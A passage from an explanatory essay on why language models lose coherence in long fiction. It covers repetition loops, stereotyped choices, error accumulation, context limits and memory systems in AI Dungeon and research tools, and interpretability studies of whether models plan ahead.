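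Loops became rarer as models grew and training data improved, but they returned with reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested open models on competition mathematics. With greedy decoding, a 1.5-billion-parameter model looped in 30 percent of its answers, while the 32-billion-parameter model it was trained to imitate looped in 4 percent. Several models that don't reason this way rarely looped.

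Part of their explanation is arithmetic. Suppose the training text moves forward 70 percent of the time and goes back to the start 30 percent of the time. If the model can't tell which of five ways forward is correct, it splits the 70 percent evenly and gives each 14 percent. Going back, at 30 percent, is then the most likely single choice, so greedy decoding picks it every time. Pipis and colleagues demonstrated this in small artificial mazes, not in fiction, but a scene also has many possible ways forward, each of them improbable, and a character can always nod, as the Gamer does through much of his conversation.

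A higher temperature gets the model out of the loop but doesn't teach it the route through the maze. In one version of the task, a model sampled at temperature 1 took 67 steps on average, while a perfect learner would have taken 25. Developers usually recommend a temperature between 0.6 and 1 for reasoning models, partly to avoid loops, according to *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026).

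Loops were already uncommon in the strongest models of 2025. For *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) wrote 700 arithmetic and logic problems designed to cause them. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro looped on 5 to 7 percent of the problems, while many open models looped on 20 to 60 percent. On two ordinary benchmarks, Claude and Gemini didn't loop at all.

Very long output is a harder case, at least for open models. *POLARIS* (2026) examines stories by LongWriter-Zero-32B, a model built for long writing. In a typical story, 58 percent of the lines were exact copies of earlier lines, and the repetition grew with length. *LoopGuard* (2026) finds that variety stays high for a while, then drops sharply and doesn't recover, and that the drop comes later in larger models. *On Stable Long-Form Generation* (2026) describes a failure with the same pattern, in which the text is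 coherent for 18 chapters, becomes ungrammatical in the next two, and in chapter 21 repeats phrases such as "greatly esteemed" without end.

### The pull of the typical

Suppose a story establishes early on that Sally is a man. The next pronoun for Sally should then be "he", but in nearly all the text the model was trained on, Sally is "she", so the model may write "she" and contradict the story.

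*Robust Pronoun Fidelity with English LLMs* (2024) measured this kind of error with sentences about occupations. For example, the first sentence refers to a technician as "they", the next refers to a customer as "she", and the model must then choose a pronoun for the technician. "They" is correct, "she" is the most recent pronoun, and "he" matches the stereotype. Adding a single sentence about another person cut accuracy by 34 percent, while people make almost no errors on the test.

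In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026) copied parts of the models' internal activity from one sentence into another and checked whether the pronoun changed. The stated pronoun, the recent one and the stereotype all influenced the answer at once, and a weighted mixture of the three accounted for at least 91 percent of the choices in ten open models. In some of these errors, therefore, the model still has the fact, but other influences outweigh it.

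The models in that study date from 2024 and early 2025, so it doesn't show how often the best current models make this mistake. Sometimes a model even gives reasons for the typical answer. In an example from *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry* (2025), a Mistral model was told that Li Wei lives in Russia and then asked who lives there. It answered that Li Wei does not, because the name is Chinese.

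The same pull still affects what stories are about. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) reports lighthouses in half of the 20,000 stories generated for an experiment. In a sample that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote when prompted only to write a story, the lighthouse keeper is called Elias. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) traces the pattern to 3,053 stories in the later training data of one open model.

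One cause of this sameness is preference training, in which people compare answers and further training makes the preferred kind more probable. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that people tend to prefer text that was already probable under the model, even when the answers are equally correct, so the training can reinforce whatever was conventional. The sameness is then in the probabilities themselves, and changing the sampling rule has a limited effect on it. But it isn't inevitable, since the same paper finds that some models, on some data, are more varied than the human text they should match.

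A story about Elias and his lighthouse may contain no contradiction, but as with Sally's pronoun, the usual choice has replaced the particular one. If this also happens to the plot, an ending that would suit any story can replace the one the plot was building toward, but counting how often lighthouses appear doesn't measure that.

### Writing on from its own mistakes

In ordinary next-token training, the model continues human text, but when it generates a story, it continues its own text, errors included. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. One odd sentence may make the context unlike anything in the training data, which would make further odd sentences more likely.

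Even without that effect, small risks add up. Suppose each sentence has a 0.2 percent chance of introducing an error, whatever came before. The chance that a story of 600 sentences has none is

0.998⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 0.30

If each sentence independently has a 99.8% chance of being correct, a novel of 6,000 sentences has about a one in 165,000 chance of containing no errors. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) traces the best-known version of this argument, which counts tokens instead of sentences, to the AI researcher Yann LeCun in 2023. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) emphasizes a more hopeful result of the same formula. Halving the error rate doubles the length at which a text has a 50% chance of being free of errors, from about 346 sentences (log 0.5 / log 0.998) to 693.

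The calculation assumes that errors are independent, and the result depends heavily on this. If 0.2 percent of sentences contain an error, a story of 600 sentences has 1.2 errors on average. If the same number of errors came in bursts of ten, the average story would have only 0.12 bursts, and about 89 percent of stories would have no errors. The calculation treats every error as permanent, although a writer can explain one away in the next line. It also covers only contradictions, not the lack of a goal.

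Tianxing He and colleagues tested whether errors build up as a model writes. They had a model continue either human text or its own, and people rated the results. If exposure bias were serious, the continuations of human text should have been much better, and the gap should have widened as the preceding text got longer. Quality differed by about 1 percent and consistency with the preceding text by about 3 percent, and neither gap clearly grew. Even after a long run of random words, the model produced a mostly grammatical sentence about a politician who had died of "mild cancer of the left foot".

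That example also shows the limits of the result. The model became fluent again, but a story also needs it to return to the same events and people. The rated continuations were 20 tokens long and followed at most 80 tokens of a Wikipedia-style article, which leaves little room for the contradictions that can arise between chapters of a story.

Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) got the opposite result with longer texts in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*. They had the smallest GPT-2 write up to 512 tokens and measured how far its predictions departed from those of a version fine-tuned on Wikipedia. The accumulated error grew almost with the square of the length, so doubling the length nearly quadrupled the error. It was 61 percent higher with greedy decoding, and 39 percent higher with unadjusted sampling, than it would be for a model whose errors didn't build up. Perplexity doesn't capture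 this because it scores the model only on human text. But their error measure compares one model's probabilities with another's, and much of the excess may come from repetition rather than broken plots.

Sinha and colleagues ran a more direct test on newer models. On each turn, the model had to look up a number in a list and add it to a running total. The researchers then rewrote the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of the model's previous answers was wrong. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the model was on turn 100. Length alone affected larger models less, but even very large ones became less accurate when the record contained their own mistakes. In this task at least, one error makes the next more likely, so errors are not independent.

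The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reasoned through each turn before answering. They stayed just as accurate when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. GPT-5 could carry out 2,176 additions in a single turn with at least 80 percent accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet. Adding numbers is much simpler than writing a novel, so this doesn't show that reasoning keeps a story consistent. Models that answered without reasoning did better when the earlier turns were deleted. That wouldn't work for a story, because the next chapter has to agree with the earlier text, including its mistakes.

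## What the system remembers of the story so far

A new chapter can stay consistent with the earlier ones only if the model's input contains them or some record of them. Until recently, context windows were far too small to hold a novel, and those in AI Dungeon usually still are.

### How soon a story outgrows the window

GPT-2's context window held 1,024 tokens. An English token averages about three-quarters of a word, so the window held roughly 770 words, or three pages of a paperback. By the fourth page, the first had begun to drop out. The website The Long Context puts GPT-3's window at just over 2,000 tokens. According to Google's *What is a long context window?*, the Gemini models went from 32,000 tokens to as many as a million with Gemini 1.5 Pro. Anthropic's documentation page *Claude Fable 5* also gives a million for that 2026 model.

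| Model | Window in tokens | Approximate words | Share of a 90,000-word novel |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1,024 | 770 | 0.9% |
| GPT-3 | about 2,000 | 1,500 | 1.7% |
| Gemini before 1.5 Pro | 32,000 | 24,000 | 27% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1,000,000 | 750,000 | more than eight novels |

Claude Fable 5 can write up to 128,000 tokens, or about 96,000 words, in one reply, so in principle it could write a whole novel with every earlier page still in its input.

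AI Dungeon's players get much less, because longer inputs cost more to process. Free players have up to 4,000 tokens and those on the $49.99 plan up to 32,000, according to AI Dungeon's *Memberships & Benefits*. The limit also varies by model. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, *AI Models and their Differences* lists 2,000 tokens for free players and 128,000 for the most expensive plans. With replies of 150 tokens, the setting recommended for many of the game's models, and commands of 20, a 4,000-token window holds 23 turns if nothing else has to go in it.

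### What a model finds in a long context

Even when a detail fits in the context window, the model may not use it. Language models tend to use information near the beginning or end of their input better than information in between, an effect called "lost in the middle". *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) cites research that still finds this effect in advanced systems. Chroma's *Context Rot*, a test of 18 models from around 2025, found that they became less reliable as the input grew, even on simple tasks. Chroma has a commercial interest in this finding because it sells software for retrieving short passages from large collections, but other tests have had similar results.

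One of these is MRCR v2, which OpenAI says measures how well a model integrates information spread across long documents. In a version with eight planted items and inputs of up to a million tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76 percent, GPT-5.4 scored 36.6 and Gemini 3 Pro 24.5, according to *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026). GPT-5.5 improved to 74 percent, but Claude Opus 4.7 fell to 32.2, according to the website CodingFleet. These models all have about the same advertised context window, so its size is a poor guide to how well a model will use it. Anthropic reports that its newer Fable 5 stays focused across millions of tokens in long tasks and improves its work using notes it has written for itself.

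Tests on fiction have had mixed results. Fiction.liveBench has 36 questions about 30 stories, each cut to several lengths that keep the key details, according to Epoch AI. In 2025 OpenAI's o3 answered every question correctly at 128,000 tokens, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 90.6 percent, The Decoder reported. But *Too Long, Didn't Model* (2026) tested seven leading models on summarizing a novel's plot, describing the state of its world and reporting how much time had passed in the story. It found that none kept a stable understanding beyond 64,000 tokens (about 48,000 words).

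These results are compatible because a question about one detail identifies what to look for, while reporting how much time has passed requires keeping track of the whole book. Writing the next chapter is harder still in one respect, because no question directs the model to what the book has already said about the detective's eyes before it describes them again.

### What AI Dungeon sends to the model

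AI Dungeon now assembles its input from nine parts, in an order set out in AI Dungeon's *What goes into the Context sent to the AI?*:

1. AI instructions, which are general rules such as writing in the second person.
2. Plot essentials, the facts that the player wants the model to have on every turn.
3. Story cards, which are notes on characters, places or ideas. The program includes a card only if one of its trigger words has come up recently.
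4. The story summary, a running account of the plot.
5. Memories, which are short summaries of earlier stretches of play.
6. History, meaning the latest actions and replies, word for word.
7. The author's note, a brief piece of guidance on style or theme.
8. The player's last action.
9. Front memory, which is text added by a player's script, if there is one.

The author's note comes near the end of the context, where a model is likely to give it weight. AI Dungeon's *How do I manage my Context?*, a 2026 guide, calls the note "extremely powerful" for steering the story, but warns that a long one can make the model lose track of the story by separating the history from the last action. The summary and the memories are in the middle, which may be the worst place for them.

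Story cards depend on exact spelling. According to the guide, if a player gives Emily's card the trigger "Em", the card will also appear whenever the text contains "gems", "stem" or "them". But if the text refers to Emily only as "the captain", her card won't appear unless the player has listed that as a trigger.

### The 70 percent rule

AI Dungeon divides the nine parts into two groups. Story cards, memories and history are "dynamic", and the program fits in as much of them as it can. The rest are "required", but they may take up at most 70 percent of the window. If they exceed that, the program first includes the last action and any front memory in full. It then adds the author's note, plot essentials, AI instructions and story summary, in that order, until it reaches the limit. It cuts the end off the first part that doesn't fit and leaves out anything after that.

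In a window of 4,000 tokens, the limit is 2,800. Suppose a player has written long instructions and has no script:

| Required part, in order of priority | Length in tokens | Tokens sent |
|---|---|---|
| Last action | 50 | 50 |
| Author's note | 150 | 150 |
| Plot essentials | 900 | 900 |
| AI instructions | 800 | 800 |
| Story summary | 1,200 | 900 |
| Total | 3,100 | 2,800 |

The summary loses its last 300 tokens. If it tells the plot in order, those are the most recent events it covers.

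The dynamic parts share the remaining 1,200 tokens. About a quarter (300) goes to story cards, half (600) to history and a quarter (300) to memories. At 170 tokens a turn, the model receives three full turns of the story as the player read it, fewer than the eight exchanges that Walton described in 2019. The program checks only the last four actions for trigger words, because it checks further back only when story cards have more than 500 tokens.

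If the player cuts the required parts to 1,000 tokens, the program sends all of them and has 3,000 tokens left. History then gets 1,500 tokens, or almost nine turns, and the search for triggers covers seven actions. Writing less background can therefore let the model receive more of the story so far.

The 2026 guide gives the same order of priority, but according to the guide, the program cuts story cards and history before any required part. Although the guide doesn't mention the 70 percent limit, it refers readers to the page with that rule for details, so the limit probably still applies.

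### Running summaries

AI Dungeon updates the story summary every 15 actions and compresses it when it gets too long, according to AI Dungeon's *All About the Memory System*. If the player goes back and changes an early event, the summary keeps the old version, which can cause contradictions in the story until the player corrects it by hand.

*RecurrentGPT* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) describes a complete writing system built around a running summary. At each step, ChatGPT receives the previous passage, a plan of three to five sentences for the next one, a summary of 10 to 20 sentences, and a few older passages found by a search. It then writes a new passage of 200 to 400 words, three possible plans for what follows, and a revised summary without whatever no longer seems relevant. When no human is involved, the model chooses one of the plans and revises it in response to another prompt.

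Readers compared RecurrentGPT's stories with those from a simpler system that kept asking ChatGPT to continue. For science fiction of about 6,000 words, 86.5 percent found RecurrentGPT's story more coherent, and 14.3 percent found the other more coherent. These figures add up to slightly more than 100, as do several others in the paper, so they are best treated as approximate.

The researchers also removed each kind of memory in turn. In science fiction, readers found the full system more coherent than the version without a summary by 65.1 percent to 31.0, and more coherent than the version without the search by 71.3 to 27.8. They also found the full system more interesting, but by smaller margins, 58.9 to 44.2 over the version without a summary and 51.4 to 40.0 over the version without the search. Replacing ChatGPT with GPT-4 affected interest much more, with readers preferring the GPT-4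 version by 73.4 to 21.3.

RecurrentGPT can generate text indefinitely, but Zhou and colleagues report testing it only up to about 5,000 words. A 15-sentence summary might contain 300 words, which is one for every 17 words of a 5,000-word story, but only one for every 300 words of a 90,000-word novel.

A summary leaves out whatever seemed unimportant when the model wrote it, which may include a locked drawer in chapter three that hasn't yet affected the plot. Language models may also choose to keep different details than people would. *Attention Flows* (2026) found that their summaries of novels differ systematically from human ones in style and in how they map a book's concepts.

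Spindle, a 2022 tool for writing branching stories, used a cruder kind of summary. *Spinning Coherent Interactive Fiction through Foundation Model Prompts*, by Calderwood, Wardrip-Fruin and Mateas, explains that the tool reduces the story to lists of people, places, pronouns and events before asking GPT-3 for the next passage. Each event has a subject, a verb and an object, as in "you packed bag". If there are more than 32 events, the program deletes every second one and repeats this until 32 or fewer remain, so a list of 100 shrinks to 50 and then to 25. An event's position in the list determines whether it is kept, even if the event is a murder.

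The researchers tried several versions of the prompt on an opening in which a tornado has left the player alone with Robert and Maya. Given only the title of the next passage, GPT-3 wrote about collecting a daughter from daycare and then about a sword fight. Adding the lists of people and places brought Robert and Maya back, but the passages still seldom followed the plot. After the researchers added the events, the player went outside to protect everyone and found about 20 children in the rubble of a house. These are selected examples, and Calderwood and colleagues acknowledge that without a formal evaluation they can't say objectively how much coherence improved.

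### Retrieval by similarity

A program can store many pieces of the story and look up the ones it needs, rather than rely on one summary. AI Dungeon turns every six actions and their replies into a short memory. A second model converts each memory into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. On each turn, the program also converts the latest action into an embedding, ranks the stored memories by their similarity to it, and sends as many of the top ones as will fit to the model that writes the story. If the player returns to the town of Castlebrook, memories of Castlebrook should come up.

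RecurrentGPT searches with the plan for the next passage instead of with the latest action. This seems better for fiction because the plan describes what is about to happen.

Both methods miss facts that matter but don't resemble the search text. Suppose a player swore to a dying friend never to lie, and now falsely tells a guard that he is a merchant. The closest memories will probably be about guards and merchants, not the oath. Detective fiction depends on facts that are hard to find in this way. *Beyond Linear Context* (2026) points out that the deciding clue is often a hundred pages from the question, in a paragraph "that looks like scenery" and that calls the same person by another name.

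Retrieval also separates a memory from the events that came before and after it. A search for the sword may find the scene in which the player hid it in a chest but miss the later one in which a thief took it. The retrieved memory is out of date, and using it would create a consistency error.

AI Dungeon also limits how many memories it stores. Free players can keep 25, enough for 150 actions, and the largest regular plan allows 800. When the bank is full, AI Dungeon deletes the least used ones, so an early clue that no search has yet found is among the first it removes.

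### An explicit record of the story

A third kind of memory stores the story state as separate entries that the program can update and check. Latitude built one for Voyage, a more traditional role-playing game than AI Dungeon, to track health, inventory and quests. According to AI Dungeon's *What is the Memory System?*, the company left these entries out when it adapted Voyage's memory for AI Dungeon, because AI Dungeon is "a collaborative storytelling experience".

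*ConWriter* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to prose fiction without training a new model. It divides the story into scenes and keeps a two-part record. The fixed part contains the premise, the rules of the world, the characters' attributes, the style and the task instructions. The changing part lists past events, the current state of each character and object, their relations, the timeline, and any constraints that later scenes must still meet.

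For each scene, ConWriter goes through the following steps:

1. It selects the relevant entries from the record, such as the characters involved, recent events and unresolved plot threads.
2. It sets three kinds of conditions: what must be true before the scene, what the scene must make true, and what it must not make true. It also checks that the record supports the first kind.
3. The language model writes a draft, with hints about mistakes that this model tends to make.
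4. The program counts the violations, V = V_pre + V_post + V_forbid + V_facet. The first three terms correspond to the three kinds of conditions. The last covers broader errors in the timeline, characters, facts, common sense and style. A draft passes only if V = 0.
5. If it fails, the model rewrites the sentences at fault and the program checks the scene again, up to a fixed number of attempts.
6. Once a scene passes, the program extracts what has changed and updates the record.

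Before the scene in which Ragnar rebuilds the library, the library must be in ruins and the book of essence destroyed. Afterward, the library must be standing and Ragnar must have the book. He must still be unable to read the language that no human understands. AI Dungeon's version restored the library but left out the book, so it would fail the requirement that Ragnar have the book afterward, and the model would have to add it.

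ConWriter also estimates how uncertain the model was about each sentence, and checks scenes more thoroughly where uncertainty is high. If the model's token probabilities aren't available, the program uses variety of wording and density of punctuation instead, which seems a poor guide to whether a sentence contradicts an earlier chapter. A high uncertainty score alone can't fail a scene.

If every attempt fails, ConWriter rejects the scene and leaves the record unchanged. The finished story contains only accepted scenes, so an error that the model can't fix may leave a hole in the plot.

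### How well the record works

Li and colleagues tested ConWriter on 20 story tasks at three minimum lengths, using the language models Qwen3.5-Plus, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.4-nano. They compared it with the same models writing directly and with DOME, an earlier system that combines an outline with memory. A language model acting as a judge counted the consistency errors. The table gives errors per 10,000 words, averaged over the three writing models.

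| Minimum length | Direct | DOME | ConWriter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 words | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| 6,000 words | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| 12,000 words | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.17 |

ConWriter did best at every length, but its advantage shrank as the stories grew. The longest stories tested were only about an eighth the length of a novel.

The numbers of errors are small. The rates and story lengths imply that DeepSeek made about 10 errors in its 20 shortest stories when it wrote directly, and 1 with ConWriter. At 12,000 words, the count fell from about 16 to 8. For GPT-5.4-nano at that length, the reported 59 percent reduction is a drop from 2 errors to 1, in stories that were also a third longer.

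A further test with DeepSeek, at 3,000 words, suggests that a record needs checks to be much use. The full system made 0.13 errors per 10,000 words. Removing the changing part of the record raised the rate to 0.75, and keeping the record but removing the structured checks raised it almost as much, to 0.68. Removing the uncertainty estimates raised it to 0.55. The reduced versions also wrote about twice as much text, so the comparison is imperfect.

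With all this checking, ConWriter used between 3 and 13 times as many tokens per story as direct writing on five of the tasks, depending on the model. With ConWriter, the error rate of GPT-5, a stronger model than GPT-5.4-nano, fell from 0.31 to 0.07 at 3,000 words. But in longer stories GPT-5 sometimes failed to fix the errors, or fixed them and missed the required length, so Li and colleagues report no ConWriter results for it at 6,000 or 12,000 words.

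An explicit record omits whatever the program fails to extract. *Beyond Linear Context* checked whether automatically built graphs of long novels included the paragraphs that readers had marked as clues. The graphs included 73 percent of those paragraphs in one group and only 16 percent in the other. If a clue looks like scenery, a program that records events and possessions is unlikely to store it, and a later scene can contradict it without failing any check.

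### Why memory does not supply a goal

In the library example, ConWriter could check for the book of essence only because the scene's specification included it. The program draws up these specifications from the story's premise or outline before it writes the first scene. If a specification required only that Ragnar walk around the library, the program would check just as strictly that he had done so. The record keeps the prose consistent with the plan, but it can't show whether the plan moves the story toward a goal.

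The error count doesn't measure this either. A story can have no errors even if none of its events leads to another. Li and colleagues also didn't ask readers whether ConWriter's stories were good.

RecurrentGPT writes plans, but each one covers only the next passage, so it can choose an interesting continuation every time without working toward an ending. AI Dungeon leaves much of the direction to the player. When its Nova model writes scenes that don't advance the story, one of the game's suggestions is to "progress the story yourself with your actions".

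ConWriter's list of unresolved constraints comes closest to a narrative goal. If chapter three introduced a locked drawer, for example, the list could keep track of it until a later scene opened it. That would prevent a loose end, but somebody would still have to decide what was in the drawer.

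## Whether a next-word predictor can aim at an ending

To decide what is in the locked drawer, a storyteller has to choose something the text hasn't reached yet and let it shape the earlier chapters. Riedl argued that a language model can do this only by accident. Each step of the argument is plausible, but the conclusion doesn't follow.

### The argument and its gap

1. A narrative goal is an outcome that the storyteller works toward, so it has to influence the words that come before it.
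2. Next-token training rewards a model for predicting the next token and never for a good ending.
3. When the model writes, it computes each token's probability from the earlier tokens alone.
4. Therefore no outcome influences the words before it, and a story that builds toward one does so by luck.

The inference from 3 to 4 is flawed. A novelist writing chapter one has only an idea of chapter thirty, and a model could compute something similar from the text so far.

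An example shows how this would improve its predictions. Suppose that in a detective story either the butler or the niece is guilty. Given the text so far, the probability of the next word is

P(word) = P(butler) · P(word | butler) + P(niece) · P(word | niece)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the butler is guilty in 70 percent of stories that begin this way and the niece is guilty in the rest. At this point, writers mention gloves 10 percent of the time if the butler did it and 1 percent if the niece did. The correct probability for "gloves" is then 0.7 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.073. A model that doesn't estimate where the story is going would have to reach that number some other way or have a higher loss. If the program then draws "gloves", the probability that the butler is guilty rises to 0.070 / 0.073, or 96 percent, which moves the story toward an ending that nobody chose.

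A perfect next-word predictor would produce the same stories, with the same probabilities, as a writer who chose the murderer first and then wrote toward that solution. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) treats this kind of defense of next-word prediction as tempting but incomplete. The defense shows that a next-word predictor could write with a purpose, but not that training will produce one that does.

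### A rhyme before the line

The best-known evidence that models sometimes work toward a later word comes from verse. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. In the first line, a man sees a carrot and has to "grab it". Claude's second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The model could have written most of that line without a rhyme in mind and chosen one only when it reached the last word.

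The researchers broke Claude's internal activity down into features, patterns that each correspond to a recognizable concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line.

A feature can be active without affecting anything, so the researchers intervened. When they suppressed "rabbit", Claude wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", which changes the middle of the line as well as its last word. In a sample of 25 poems, they also activated the feature for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and Claude ended the next line with that word 70 percent of the time. After a first line about the moon's gentle light, it had originally written "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" activated, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". The new line doesn't rhyme with the first, but it makes sense, and the mention of a meadow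 leads up to "green".

The researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. Either Claude doesn't always plan, or their method misses some of the plans.

### How many words ahead

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets two conditions for planning. An internal representation of a later word must cause the model to write that word (forward planning), and it must also cause the model to write earlier words that prepare for that word (backward planning).

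In their simplest test of whether language models plan ahead, researchers used a sentence that begins "Someone who handles financial records is". The next word should be "an", but only because the word after it is "accountant". Qwen-3 with 14 billion parameters got more than 80 percent of the "an" cases right, while the two smallest versions always chose "a". When the researchers switched off the features for "accountant", "an" became less probable.

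Qwen-3 planned much less when writing couplets. It showed little sign of a plan at the start of the second line, and near the end it retrieved the rhyming sound from the first line. Hanna and Ameisen could change the rhyme by altering the features for that sound, but the words leading up to the new rhyme fit it no better than the original words did. They conclude that planning several tokens ahead is rare even in the 14-billion-parameter model.

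*What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) is more positive, reporting rhyme planning in all 23 open models tested, including some with only a billion parameters. The researchers removed the last word from the second line of a generated couplet and had the model complete that line without seeing the first line. The model restored the original rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words in the line must have been leading toward it to some extent.

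*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026), a third study, helps explain the disagreement. It replaced a model's internal activity at one position with its activity from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, doing this at the line break switched the rhyme in up to 63 percent of attempts, though the test used only five pairs of couplets. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B it had almost no effect, even though information about the coming rhyme was present at the line break. Those models depended on the last word of the first line instead. A model can use "fright" to produce "night" when the rhyme is due, without having selected "night" beforehand. Finding a future word in a model's activity is therefore weak evidence that the model is using it.

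In ordinary prose, a model's activity predicts upcoming tokens only a short distance ahead. Ma and Rui trained simple classifiers to predict tokens from this activity, and eight tokens ahead, the classifiers did no better than guessing from word frequencies. *ParaScopes* (2025) examined Llama 3.2 3B at paragraph breaks and found information about the next paragraph comparable to seeing 5 to 10 tokens ahead, with only weak signs of a longer outline. How far ahead a model plans also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found short-range planning in models that generated sentences from an artificial grammar, and longer-range planning in models that had to find a path.

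Aiming at a rhyme is easier than aiming at the ending of a novel, partly because the rhyme is much closer. In Ma and Rui's couplets, the rhyming word came about eight tokens after the line break, while a 90,000-word novel runs to about 120,000 tokens. A couplet also supplies its own goal, because the first line fixes the sound and the meter shows roughly where the rhyme has to come. The ending of a novel has no fixed place or form, and it depends on events that the writer has yet to invent.

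### How many events ahead

Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, measured the distance in events instead of words. They had four open models (24 to 32 billion parameters) each write 500 stories from the prompt "Write a long story". Another language model then marked the main events, nearly 12 per story, and labeled each as changing a character's mind, a relationship, the outside world or more than one of these.

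At the end of each event, the researchers tried to predict the labels of later events from the model's internal activity. For at least four events ahead, their predictions were more accurate than predictions based only on how common each label was. Four events are about a third of an average story, which seems like a lot of foresight.

But the text also contains clues. If two characters have just quarreled, a reader can guess that their relationship will change again soon. Jung and colleagues therefore made the same predictions from the text alone, using embeddings of everything written so far. Predictions from the model's internal activity were clearly better than these only for the next event. For later events, the model's apparent foresight may be only what an attentive reader could infer. The labels are also very broad, so predicting that a relationship will change doesn't require knowing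 who will betray whom.

The researchers then continuously pushed one model's activity toward events that change relationships as it wrote each story. At one strength, the share of such events rose by 17 percentage points, and pushing the other way lowered it by 24 points. This shows the signal can steer a story, but not that the model uses it without being pushed. The same method failed on a second model, whose writing broke down under the stronger pushes.

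These results are evidence against the "except by accident" claim over the length of a line, and perhaps as far as the next event, but they provide little evidence about endings. Most of the models tested are much smaller than the strongest current ones. Hanna and Ameisen found clearer signs of lookahead in larger models, as did Ma and Rui, so current models may well look further ahead.

### A puzzle that next-token training fails to teach

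Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that next-token training can prevent a model from learning to look ahead at all. They demonstrate this with a puzzle. The model receives a shuffled list of one-way links, a start and a goal:

61→24, 7→52, 30→8, 19→27, 7→30, 27→66, 8→61, 52→19. Start: 7. Goal: 24.

Two paths lead out of 7, and the correct answer is 7, 30, 8, 61, 24. The puzzle is easy to solve backward. Only 61 leads to 24, only 8 leads to 61, and only 30 leads to 8, so the first step must be to 30.

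In training, the model's input includes the correct answer up to the number it has to predict. To predict 8, it only has to find the link that starts with 30, the number before it. It can get 61 and 24 the same way. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's body language. The cheat fails only for the first step, because two links start with 7.

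That step is now very hard to learn. Finding 30 takes three backward look-ups in a row, and an error in any of them makes the answer wrong. If the model had ten possible operations to try for each look-up, only one of the 1,000 combinations would work, and training would not reward a partly correct one. Predicting 61 and 8 could have taught the model the intermediate look-ups, but it already predicts those numbers correctly using a shortcut.

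The researchers trained several models on up to 200,000 puzzles and tested them on new ones of the same shape. A small model trained from scratch, GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, which has a different design, all did about as well as random guessing among the paths, or 50 percent with two paths and 20 percent with five. When the researchers supplied a random first step, the models nearly always followed that path to its end, whether or not it led to the goal. The failure therefore happens at the first step, unlike the gradual build-up of errors in long texts.

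Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that fiction poses the same problem. In their example, Alex and Bob are fighting an evil king when Bob turns on Alex but fails to stop him. Alex defeats Bob, who reveals as he dies that he was a double agent and failed on purpose. The writer has to know this before writing the betrayal. But a model in training has already seen the betrayal when it has to predict the explanation, so it may learn to explain betrayals without learning to prepare for them. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that such a model would invent arbitrary conflicts and then contrive resolutions. They ran no experiment on stories. The unexplained burning of Ragnar's book fits their conjecture about arbitrary conflicts, but one game isn't enough to test it.

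The puzzle may also be unusually hard to learn from. In the *FAQ* on the paper, Nagarajan expects models to succeed if the training puzzles vary in complexity. Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, showed that ordinary language models can learn the original task with changes to the training. He attributes the difficulty to the task having no smaller tasks within it that a model could learn first. Fiction has many such smaller tasks. A joke needs a punch line two sentences later, and a character who hides a key on one page may need it on the next. A model could learn from examples like these to prepare for nearby events, though it might still not learn to prepare for distant ones.

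### Changing what the model has to predict

If the cheat depends on seeing the earlier part of the answer, hiding that part should prevent it. Bachmann and Nagarajan replaced the answer in the model's input with meaningless placeholder tokens, so the model had to predict every number from the puzzle alone. This was usually so hard that the models couldn't fit even the training examples. On some of the easier puzzles, though, they learned the task and solved new ones, including the first step. In one test with GPT-2 Large, accuracy rose first for the later numbers, as one would expect if the model was learning to work backward from the goal.

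This method would not transfer directly to stories. Each puzzle has one correct answer, so the model can fill in every position separately. A story's opening has many good continuations, and a program that chose the tenth word without taking the first nine into account would mix words from different continuations. A version for fiction would have to predict further ahead while still basing its predictions on the words already chosen.

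Another remedy is to reverse the answer. When the models learned to write 24, 61, 8, 30, 7, each step took a single look-up, and even models trained from scratch could solve the puzzle. Louis Castricato and colleagues did something roughly similar with fiction, as Riedl describes in The Gradient. Their program generated stories from the last sentence backward, writing each preceding passage as an answer to how the story could have reached that point. Every passage then has something to lead to, but someone still has to supply a good last sentence.

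### The author a model imitates

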